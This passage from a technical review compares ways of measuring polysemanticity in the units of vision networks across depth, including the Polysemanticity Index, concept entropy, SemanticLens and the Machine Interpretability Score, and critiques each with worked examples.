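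Dictionary size matters even more when comparing layers. Gorton used 2 directions per unit in conv2d0 and 8 in mixed3b, and Bozoukov used 16 in mixed4a to mixed4e. Because these dictionaries grow with depth, counting the features with weight on each unit would make units look more mixed in later layers even if their purity never changed. A larger dictionary also doesn't guarantee clearer features, since sparse autoencoders don't systematically improve one automated interpretability score.

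## Scores of polysemanticity by stage in ResNets

Two studies from 2025 each used a single score to compare units at different depths in ResNets, whose four modules are also called stages. Their results differ for the last two stages. By one score, units are more polysemantic in stage 4 than in stage 3. By the other, polysemanticity peaks in stage 3 and is lower in the first and last stages. Both scores depend on whether the things a unit responds to have names, but in opposite ways, which probably explains much of the difference.

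### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored the units in stages 3 and 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their test images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, and were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. For each unit, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP to convert each patch into an embedding of 512 numbers. They then used k-means to group the embeddings into two to five clusters.

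The Index combines three measurements of these clusters. The separation $S$ compares each patch's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$. It is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over the 50 patches, and the method keeps the number of clusters that makes it highest. The class match $Q$ measures how well the clusters $l$ correspond to the class labels $y$ of the photographs:

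$$Q=\frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of each set of labels, which measures how varied the labels are, and $I$ is the information the sets share. $Q$ is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one class. The clarity of names, $D$, is how much more similar a cluster's average is to the best-matching of 1,602 text prompts than to the second-best, averaged over the clusters.

Any of these can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recalculated each one on 20 randomised versions of the data. They then expressed the real value $X$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_X$ above the randomised average $\mu_X$, squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplied the three:

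$$\hat X=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu_X)/\sigma_X}}, \qquad \text{Index}=\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

A factor at chance level is 0.5, so a unit at chance on all three has an Index of 0.125.

The median stage 4 unit scored higher than three-quarters of the stage 3 units. According to a statistical test, the chance of a difference at least this large would be far less than one in a million if the scores in both stages came from the same distribution. The highest-scoring units in stage 3 responded to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, and those in stage 4 responded to objects and parts such as dog faces and car wheels.

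Gupta and Kumar attribute the rise to superposition, saying that deep layers pack complex concepts into fewer units. But stage 4 of a ResNet-50 has twice as many units as stage 3 (2,048 versus 1,024), and they did not count the features in either stage, so it is a guess that stage 4 has too few units for its features.

### Class labels and clear names

Two of the three factors are higher when clusters match object classes or have clear names. A unit can be polysemantic without either property, and both are more common in late layers.

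The class factor can hide a mixture completely. For example, a unit in stage 4 might respond to one breed of dog and one type of car, with its 50 patches forming two clusters of 25, each from a single class. $Q$ is then 1, and shuffling the clusters brings it close to 0, so $\hat Q$ is nearly 1. A unit in stage 3 might respond to latticework and arches, also in two clusters of 25, but with each patch from a different class. $Q$ is then 0.30, and shuffling the clusters doesn't change it because no two patches share a class. $\hat Q$ is therefore exactly 0.5, which is chance level, however different latticework and arches are.

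Most real units will fall between these extremes. The table shows two invented units with equally well-separated clusters:

| Unit | $\hat S$ | $\hat Q$ | $\hat D$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cars | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Latticework and arches | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Both units respond to two unrelated things, but the first scores more than twice as high. The Index could rise from stage 3 to stage 4 even if every unit in both stages were equally mixed, because the later clusters match classes and names better. The list of prompts probably adds to this effect, since it contains 200 class names and only 67 broader concepts.

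The Index can also overrate a pure unit, because $D$ compares the two best prompts for the same cluster and never compares one cluster with another. If a unit responds to dog faces and its patches split into frontal views and profiles, both clusters can have the same clear name, and so a high $D$. If the split happens to follow breeds, $\hat Q$ is high too. Gupta and Kumar show one dog-face unit with a low $D$ and a lower Index, so the problem does not affect every such unit.

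The prompts and patches cause further difficulties. The 1,602 prompts are 267 names, each in six phrasings. The paper does not mention averaging the phrasings first. Without averaging, the two best prompts may be the same name in different sentences, and the gap between them then has little to do with how clear the name is. The patches are as wide as the unit's receptive field, but by the formula given earlier, the theoretical field at the end of stage 3 in a ResNet-50 is already more than 260 pixels wide. If Gupta and Kumar used this width, each patch covers most of the photograph, and CLIP would group the patches largely by the main object in the picture, even if the unit had responded to something else.

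### A null test that should change nothing

The separation factor has a different problem, which Gupta and Kumar do not discuss but which follows from their definition. To randomise the clusters, they multiply all of a unit's embeddings by the same random rotation matrix $R$. A rotation turns the whole set of points together and leaves every angle between them as it was:

$$\cos(Rz_i,\,Rz_j)=\cos(z_i,\,z_j)$$

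K-means and $S$ use only these angles, so the rotated embeddings should have the same clusters and the same separation as the originals. The randomised average then equals the real value, and $\hat S$ is 0.5 for every unit, whether its patches form two tight groups or none. K-means starts from random centres, so its clusters might differ slightly between runs, but these differences would be as likely to lower a unit's score as to raise it.

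The published results don't fit this. Gupta and Kumar measured how often a real unit scores higher than a randomised one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat S$ alone | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| $\hat Q$ alone | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| $\hat D$ alone | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| Index | 0.940 | 0.987 |

The separation factor should be 0.5 in both stages, but it is perfect in stage 4. The calculation must therefore have differed from the description, and the paper links to no code that would show how. Each embedding may have been rotated separately, which would scatter the patches in random directions. Nearly any set of photographs, including those for a pure unit, would form better clusters than that. The perfect score would then show that photographs are not random points, but it would be weak evidence of polysemanticity.

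If $\hat S$ was 0.5 everywhere, the whole rise from stage 3 to stage 4 comes from the two factors that reward classes and names. If a different randomisation was used, separation may also contribute to the rise, but there is no way to tell how much.

The scores of individual units are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.42, even though the 40 strongest patches are among the 50. With a different text encoder, the correlation for $D$ across 200 units was about 0.21. This instability is a bigger problem for picking out polysemantic units than for comparing stages, because an average over a thousand units can be stable even when the individual scores are not.

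To test whether the clusters matter to the network, the researchers chose ten high-scoring units in stage 4 and replaced the patch that activated each unit most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real features. The drop is odd, though, because a polysemantic unit should respond strongly to patches from either cluster, all of which are among the 50 that activate it most. The rest of the image may have interfered, since the receptive field of a unit at this depth covers nearly the whole image. The experiment did not include stage 3, so it has no bearing on the trend.

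### Concept Polysemanticity Entropy

*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the score that peaks in stage 3. It scored all 3,840 units in the output layers of the four stages of a ResNet-152. The 15 patches representing each unit were chosen by relevance rather than activation alone. Relevance estimates how much the unit contributed to the network's prediction.

GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, received all 15 patches and described each in exactly three words. It was given 13 suggested kinds of description, including object category, texture, colour, shape and edges, and was told to prefer words that fit at least five of the patches. If fewer than three such words fitted a patch, it added words specific to that patch. A smaller language model then merged words with similar meanings, such as "barrier" and "fence".

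The score is the entropy of the words that remain, so it is high if describing a unit's patches takes many different words and low if a few words keep recurring. Without an adjustment, it would be misleadingly high for the purest units, because normalised entropy is highest when all the words are equally common. If all 15 patches were described as "shark, water, blue", the three words would be equally common and the unit would get the maximum score of 1.

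Yu and colleagues therefore add invented words, each counted once, until there are at least 15 different words. With 15 patches and three words for each, there are 45 words in total. If $n_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs and $P$ is the number of different words after merging, then

$$p_i=\frac{n_i}{45+\text{Pad}}, \qquad H=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log(P+\text{Pad})}, \qquad \text{Pad}=\max(0,\,15-P)$$

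where the sum includes the invented words.

For the shark unit, $P$ is 3 and 12 invented words are needed, which makes 57 words in total. The three real words each have a probability of 15/57 and the invented ones 1/57. The entropy is 1.905, and dividing by $\log 15$, or 2.708, gives 0.70. The same calculation for two other invented units gives:

| What GPT-4o writes for the 15 patches | Different words | Invented words | Score |
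|---|---|---|---|
| "Shark, water, blue" for all 15 | 3 | 12 | 0.70 |
| One set of three words for 8 patches, an unrelated set for the other 7 | 6 | 9 | 0.85 |
| "Shark" for all 15, plus two words that occur nowhere else | 31 | 0 | 0.85 |

The first two rows are in the right order, although 0.70 is a high score for an almost perfectly consistent unit. The unit in the last row also responds only to sharks, but it scores the same as the unit with two unrelated meanings. GPT-4o has to give every patch three words, so it describes the background after naming the sharks, and a varied background raises the score as much as a second meaning does.

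Scores for real units ranged from about 0.5 to 1. Those well below 0.70 presumably occur when the smaller model merges words that GPT-4o had given to the same patch. One unit in stage 4, whose patches have sharks, water and the colour blue in common, scored 0.81 because some patches showed other things, such as a burger.

### The peak in stage 3

The average score was highest in stage 3. Yu and colleagues conclude that networks represent elementary features and abstract concepts more cleanly than the ambiguous concepts in between. The number of different words per unit, which doesn't rely on the invented words, also fell, from an average of 18.3 in stage 3 to 12.7 in stage 4.

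However, a larger vocabulary does not necessarily mean more meanings. A unit that responds to a grid pattern may have patches showing fences, waffles and nets. Its score approaches 1 if GPT-4o names the objects, but is moderate if GPT-4o writes "grid" for all of them. Such patterns are typical of the middle of a network, whereas many early units respond to a colour and many late ones to an object, and GPT-4o has an obvious word for either. Merging similar words also removed the most words in stage 3, 4.4 per unit compared with 3.5 on average, so any similar words left unmerged would probably inflate that stage's score the most.

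Padding with invented words may add to the contrast, because it lowers the scores of units that would otherwise score 1 despite having very uniform patches, and these units are mostly in stages 1 and 4. The padding corrects a real error, but the size of the correction depends on the minimum number of words, which was set at 15.

Describing stage 3 as "in between" is also misleading, because its output comes after 47 of this network's 50 blocks. The four stages of a ResNet-152 have 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, so the score drops over the last three blocks. The study has no measurements from inside stage 3, so the peak could lie anywhere in those 36 blocks.

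Yu and colleagues checked the score by showing people 300 pairs of units, with three people judging each pair. Their choice of the more polysemantic unit agreed with the score for 75% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The raters were told to choose the unit with more common concepts, using the same 13 kinds of description and the same minimum of five patches as GPT-4o. By that rule, "shark, water, blue" counts as three concepts. The agreement shows that GPT-4o describes patches roughly as people do, but it is weak evidence that the score measures polysemanticity, because the raters did not judge whether a unit's patches were unrelated.

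The researchers also scored the image-recognition half of a CLIP model built on ResNet-50. Its scores were higher than those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but again peaked in the intermediate stages and were lowest in stage 4. The first stage of the CLIP model also had high scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's scores are higher because the ImageNet photographs used for the test differ from the captioned images CLIP learned from, and because CLIP has to cover more concepts. Both explanations are plausible for late units but fit the first stage less well, because edges and colours occur in almost any collection of photographs.

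### Why the two scores disagree

The difference between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 cannot explain the disagreement, because stage 4 also had the lowest entropy score in a ResNet-50. The two studies used different images and numbers of patches, and chose the patches in different ways. Any of these differences could contribute.

Deeper networks had higher average scores than shallower ones when Yu and colleagues chose patches by relevance, but lower scores when they chose patches by activation, as Gupta and Kumar did. The selection method may also affect comparisons between stages, but the published averages do not separate the stages for each method.

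Even with identical patches, the two scores could rank units in opposite orders. Suppose GPT-4o writes "dog, fur, animal" for 8 patches of the invented unit for dogs and cars, and "car, wheel, metal" for the other 7. For the invented unit for latticework and arches, it writes "grid" for 8 patches and "arch" for the other 7, but the remaining two words are different for every patch because the patterns appear on many different objects.

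| Unit | Polysemanticity Index | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cars | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Latticework and arches | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Each unit has two meanings. The first unit scores higher on the Index because its clusters match classes and have clear names. The second has the higher entropy score because its patches have fewer words in common. Units in stage 4 more often respond to things with common names, so they tend to appear more polysemantic on the Index and less so on the entropy score.

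This would produce the observed disagreement even if the two stages were equally mixed, but either stage could still be more mixed than the other. A direct test would be to calculate both scores on the same patches from the same network, then repeat the comparison using only units whose patches have equally clear names in both stages.

### Scores without names

Measuring whether a unit's patches fall into distinct groups does not require names. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines two scores that use only the similarity between image embeddings. PURE, also led by Dreyer, groups a unit's images by the earlier units that contributed to them.

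The clarity of a unit is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its patches. For polysemanticity, the method divides the patches into two clusters, adds up the embeddings $v$ in each, and compares the sums:

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{v\in V_1}v,\;\sum_{v\in V_2}v\Big)$$

An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose a unit has 15 patches, which the method divides into groups of 8 and 7.

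| Similarity between patches | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every pair | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 within each group, 0.2 between the groups | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.48 for every pair | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The last two units have the same clarity, but one has two distinct meanings and the other has a single loose theme, like the shark unit with varied backgrounds. The entropy score was the same for both kinds of unit, whereas this polysemanticity score differs clearly between them.

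Dreyer and colleagues also tested their score against a more direct human judgement of polysemanticity. Participants looked at a unit's 20 strongest patches and decided whether they had one common theme, two, three or more, or none. Some sets mixed patches from two clear units to check that participants were paying attention. Across their studies of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity, the computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score also matched people's judgements better than an alternative based on how much clearer the patches become after splitting.

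Dreyer and colleagues compared the units in the penultimate layers of common networks. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a ResNet-50 with longer training had clearer units than the standard one. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, and they suggest this is because it has too few units for its features. The ResNet-18 result is consistent with the entropy scores based on activation, which also fell as networks got deeper, but not with those based on relevance.

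In smaller experiments on a subset of ImageNet, penalizing the total activation of the penultimate layer made the units clearer and less polysemantic in almost all cases. Training on a harder task, with many classes instead of just animals and objects, made the units clearer but also more polysemantic. A layer's polysemanticity therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, even at a fixed depth.

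A comparison of penultimate layers cannot show how polysemanticity changes within a network. The same score could be calculated for every stage, which would avoid the problem with names but could still introduce bias. The model that provides the embeddings may group images by object, as CLIP did with the toy windmills and dog ears in PURE, and units that respond to abstract patterns would then look more polysemantic than they are.

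Newer methods also try to avoid fixing the number of clusters in advance. In *DPMI* (2026), Gupta and Kumar wrote that the field still lacked a principled continuous score for polysemanticity, which suggests that they did not consider their earlier Index definitive. Their new score estimates the number of clusters from the data and measures how different the clusters are, which the name factor in the Index did not measure. On an artificial benchmark, the new score's rank correlation with the true degree of polysemanticity was 0.755.

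*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) likewise determines the number of clusters separately for each unit. Lee and colleagues designed it to study how polysemanticity varies with depth in both ResNets and vision transformers, using the same procedure for both. In SemanticLens, by contrast, the researchers had to crop patches differently for transformers because their usual method was not available there.

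## Measures that need no concept names, from VGG-16 to 835 models

The Polysemanticity Index and the entropy score disagree partly because both depend on whether a unit's preference has a name. Another approach avoids names by testing whether people can predict how a unit will respond.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that barely activate it. Participants had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the unit more, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

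Ten participants were right in 92% of trials when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthesised images, and they were close to guessing when there were no examples. In a second experiment, 23 people were right in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Units chosen because they looked easy to interpret were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

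Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers and in all branches of the modules. Participants could match stripes and textures from early layers as well as object parts from late ones, without knowing which layer a unit came from. Accuracy showed no clear decline with depth, as it should have if late units were much harder to make sense of than early ones.

But the test is lenient towards polysemantic units. Suppose five of a unit's nine strong examples show cats and four show cars, and the new photographs show a cat and a foggy field. Almost anyone would choose the cat. The unit is not pure, but it is predictable because the examples show both of its meanings. A unit that responds to one subtle pattern in many different objects could score worse. Borowski and colleagues found that the difficult units tended to have varied examples, or features that matched no human concept, while the easy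 ones had clear shapes or object parts. The researchers were also often surprised that participants had found the right image at all.

The choice of images also helps early units. The researchers ranked photographs by a unit's average activation over the whole map, so the top photographs for an edge detector are likely to be full of edges at the right angle, like those in a striped shirt or a fence. This makes the pattern easy to see. The same unit would have scored close to zero on Network Dissection.

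### 767 units in nine models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test online with 767 units from seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For each model, they usually drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so the wide late layers did not dominate the sample. They left out the very first convolutional layers. Thirty people judged each unit.

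People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. For most models, a layer's depth had no substantial correlation with its score. The exceptions were two CLIP models (a ResNet and a transformer), whose later layers scored clearly higher than their early ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. Yu and colleagues' 2025 entropy scores fit this conclusion, since the first stage of their CLIP model also looked unusually mixed and the last stage cleanest.

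The lack of a correlation in the other models does not rule out a trend with depth. If the true accuracy for a unit is 80%, an estimate from 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. ResNet-50 has roughly a hundred convolution and normalisation layers, so 84 units is less than one per layer. A modest trend could easily go undetected with so few units and such noisy estimates. The test was also a rank correlation, which detects a steady rise or fall but can be close to zero if accuracy falls and then rises.

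The high scores also depend on extreme images. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme new photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples it fell almost to chance. The units that people had predicted best in the easy version did not reliably stay predictable in the harder one. Activations tapered off smoothly from the top, with no separate peak, so there is no sign that the milder photographs belong to a different kind of response. People had therefore learned what activates a unit most strongly, but not how it behaves in general. The same gap between a unit's strongest responses and its general behaviour explains the low hit rates of the object detectors that Gale and colleagues tested.

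### A similarity model in place of the person

Paying people to judge every unit of a large network would be far too expensive. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with a program. It used LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another trained network, and chose the new photograph closest to any of the strong examples. Its choices agreed most with people's choices in the first two stages of a ResNet-50, reaching 0.71 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Agreement was lower in later stages. A similarity model can thus match people's choices better at one depth than at another, which would distort any comparison between layers.

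Klindt and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to the first stage of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They scored each of the 256 units by how similar its five strongest images were to each other. Then they grouped images with similar activations by k-means and used the centres of the groups as new directions. These directions scored higher than the units, so even an early layer has combinations of units whose strongest images are more alike than those of single units. They also summed the activations of pairs of units. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two units, but some scored higher, and low-scoring units gained most from a good partner.

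These results support Gorton's finding that early units are not the clearest description of an early layer, but they do not show that training caused the mixing. In an untrained network, the k-means directions were also clearer than the units. And 256 units form 32,640 pairs, so some pairs would look clearer by chance.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a more accurate replacement for the human participant, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity model whose developers adjusted it to match human judgements of which images look alike. Let $E^+$ be the strong examples, $E^-$ the weak ones, and $s(q,E)$ the average DreamSim similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in $E$. The score first calculates how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

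$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

It then compares the strongly activating new image $q^+$ with the weakly activating one $q^-$, and averages over $N=20$ pairs:

$$\text{MIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q_i^+)-\Delta(q_i^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Each term is the estimated probability of a correct choice. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the choice is, and the paper gives its value as 0.16. The formula multiplies by $\alpha$, but the calculation presumably divides by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket cannot exceed 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would cap the score at about 0.65, but the easiest units averaged 0.99.

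An invented example shows how mixed units score. Suppose two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6 and two unrelated images have a similarity of 0.3. The last column gives the result when only the nearest example counts, as in the program Klindt and colleagues used in 2023.

| What activates the unit | Average similarity of $q^+$ to strong examples | Score with the average | Score with the nearest example |
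|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cats and cars, half each | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| One loose theme, with similarity 0.45 for every pair | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nothing in common | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging penalises a unit that responds to both cats and cars, while the nearest-example rule ignores the mixture. But the average gives the same score to a unit with two distinct meanings and a unit with one loose theme. A change in the Machine Interpretability Score from layer to layer could therefore come from either kind of unit, so it is not a direct measure of polysemanticity.

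### How well the score matches people

Across the units that people had judged in 2023, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect score could have reached only about 0.82, because only 30 people judged each unit. When the scores and human accuracy were each averaged by model, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers had used 5% of the judged units to set $\alpha$, but fitting one constant carries little risk of overfitting.

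They also made predictions about units no one had judged yet. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to take the two-choice test. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. This is stronger support than the first correlation, although choosing units from both ends of the range makes a high correlation easier to get.

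Both figures pool units from different depths, so the score could match people well overall and still be slightly too low for textures and too high for objects. DreamSim builds on models with training like CLIP's, so it may share any bias that CLIP has towards objects. The LPIPS results show that this kind of uneven agreement can occur, though there the early layers had the advantage. Comparing the score with human accuracy separately for early, middle and late units would test this directly.

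### The depth curve over 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models, almost all from a popular software library. Every model had at least some training on ImageNet. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores.

The researchers gave each layer a position between 0 and 1 within its network, sorted the layers into 30 groups by position, and averaged the scores in each group. The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily until the last tenth, then drops again. The correlation between depth and the group averages was 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, similar for two types of normalisation layer, and close to zero for a third type, group normalisation.

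On this measure, the common picture holds at the start of the network, where units are easy to predict, but is wrong about most of the rest. The least predictable units come early, and people should find units at 80% of the depth easier to predict than units at 20%. The final drop in predictability fits the common picture but covers only a small part of the network.

A correlation of 0.85 measures how regular the rise is, not how large. The calculation also used averages of many layers, which removes most of the variation between individual layers and networks. Averages also don't show how many units change. In the models with the most varied units, the scores formed two clusters, one of predictable units and one only slightly above chance. The curve could fall because all units become a little less predictable or because a few become almost unpredictable, and these two cases have very different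 implications for purity.

The researchers left out the first and last layers of every model, so the curve runs from about the second layer to just before the output. It excludes the colour and edge filters in the first layer, which are the best examples of clean early units, and the output units, which each stand for one category by design.

Averaging by relative depth also combines layers with different functions. The first fifth of a ResNet-50 is roughly its first stage, while the first fifth of a ResNet-152 also includes most of its second stage. The 835 models include transformers, so the curve for "convolutional and linear" layers mixes them with convolutional networks. The shape of this curve may not match that of any single convolutional network.

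With that reservation, the pooled curve can be compared with the 2025 stage scores. In a ResNet-50, stage 3 ends after 13 of 16 blocks (81% of the way through), near the top of the curve. Stage 4 ends after the final drop. If ResNet-50 follows the curve, its units become harder to predict where they are purest by Yu and colleagues' entropy score. The drop fits better with the Polysemanticity Index, which rises from stage 3 to stage 4. But this is only weak evidence of more mixing, because a unit with one loose theme is just as hard to predict as a mixed one.

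### Width and training

Layers usually get wider towards the output. The block outputs of a ResNet-50, for example, grow from 256 units in stage 1 to 2,048 in stage 4. Zimmermann and colleagues found that wider convolutional and linear layers had higher scores, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, but they acknowledge that depth could explain this result. Width could also explain the long rise in the middle of the depth curve. Comparing layers of equal width would help to separate the two effects. ResNets are suitable for this because all blocks within a stage have the same output width.

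The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Before training, its average score was already above chance, and the images suggested that many units depended strongly on colour. The average jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined for the rest of training while the network's accuracy rose.

Scores rose most in later layers during the first epoch and hardly rose in early layers. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people easily recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a late unit can be highly predictable because it responds to something as simple as blue, which weakly hints that the picture contains a fish. A high score in a late layer would therefore not be evidence that its units detect objects. The later decline in scores also need not mean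 that units become polysemantic, because a complex pattern is harder to recognise even when a unit responds to nothing else.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers scored the directions from two types of sparse autoencoder, and neither was systematically better than the layer's own units. This seems to conflict with Gorton's examples from the same year, in which learned features were much clearer than the units behind them, but Gorton checked images at every level of activation, while this score uses only the extremes. A unit whose strongest images are all cats gets a high score even if it responds moderately to many unrelated things, so an autoencoder that cleaned up those moderate responses would not raise the score.

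### What single units in VGG-16 encode

Predictability combines everything a unit responds to in one number. One can instead choose a property of the image and measure how much a unit's activation reveals about it. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) did this for VGG-16 with 250 randomly chosen units per layer and 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Each of their units is a single position in an activation map, so the 250 in the first layer, which has only 64 channels, must include several positions from the same channel.

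For each position, they took the part of the photograph inside its receptive field and measured a property $X$, such as average brightness. They then calculated the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between this property and the activation $Y$, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Dividing by the entropy $H(X)$ gives a share between 0 and 1:

$$U=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}$$

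The average share changed with depth in a different way for each property:

| Property | Change with depth in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Average brightness | Falls from the first layer onwards |
| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolutional layer, then falls sharply |
| Angle of the strongest edge | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer, then falls sharply |
| Angles of the two strongest edges, as in a corner | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer, then falls more gradually |
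| Image category | Low for the first half, rises in the last convolutional layers and jumps in the fully connected ones |

This order makes sense because a network detects edges from contrast and corners from edges. The receptive-field formula gives a unit a field 10 pixels across in the third convolutional layer and 24 in the fifth. Edges therefore dominate only the early layers of VGG-16, as is commonly thought.

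Muratore and colleagues tested whether larger receptive fields alone could explain the later decline, since a patch that covers most of a photograph rarely has one dominant edge. They used hybrid networks with the same receptive fields, in which the layers up to a certain point kept their trained weights and the rest had random ones. Information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers instead of falling, so training must have removed it in the fully trained network. Information about edge angles fell considerably even through random layers, so larger fields or other features of the architecture explain part of that decline. It fell further in the last layers only with training.

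The researchers report a similar loss of information about brightness and contrast along the visual cortex of rats. The overall trends match, but no network layer corresponds exactly to one brain area.

A unit can be highly selective for one value of a property and still carry little information about that property. Suppose that edges occur at 20 equally common angles. The response of a unit that responds only to vertical edges separates vertical from the other 19 angles, but doesn't separate those 19 from one another. Its share of information is only about 0.07. A unit with a different level of activation for every angle would get the maximum of 1 without being selective for any particular angle. The average could therefore fall because units stop responding to edges or because they become more narrowly tuned to a few angles.

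Categories raise the same problem. With ten equally common categories, a perfect detector of one of them would have a share of only 0.14, and with a thousand, about 0.001. The low values in the first half of VGG-16 still suggest that early units carry little information about categories, but the size of the later rise is hard to convert into a number of detectors. Simple classifiers trained on samples of units from each layer became more accurate from the middle of the network onwards, as single units became more informative, so the rise reflects information that later layers can use.

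The class selectivity index also rises near the output. In the AlexNet that Gale and colleagues tested, it rose sharply between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which is where information about categories begins its steepest rise in VGG-16. But the index rose almost as much for each neuron's second-best class, and the information measure does not show whether a neuron separates one category or several from the rest.

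### Dimensions that models share

The most recent study in this line, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, May 2026), ranks what networks represent by how often it recurs in other networks. It analysed 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, using 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, it calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of photographs, then broke this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. A dimension counts as universal if similar dimensions appear in many other models.

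Most of the analysis used the penultimate layer. Raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each dimension and said whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Dimensions that only one network represents are therefore usually hard for people to interpret, even this close to the output.

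The researchers repeated the analysis at 10%, 50% and 90% of each network's depth. At 10%, raters labeled only 3% of the dimensions "object or concept" and another 14% "both". In the penultimate layer, they labeled 19% "object or concept". More universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, with a correlation of 0.46 at the earliest point and 0.55 at the latest. The correlation between universality and representing objects or concepts rose much more, from 0.26 to 0.61. These results extend the earlier finding about what networks represent at different depths to a large and varied set of models, without using a fixed list of concepts.

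These dimensions are not units, and the method cannot detect a change in the purity of units. It uses only the distances between the activations for different photographs, and rotating a layer's activations does not change those distances. The rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors from AlexNet's conv5 in 2017 would not have changed any of these dimensions.
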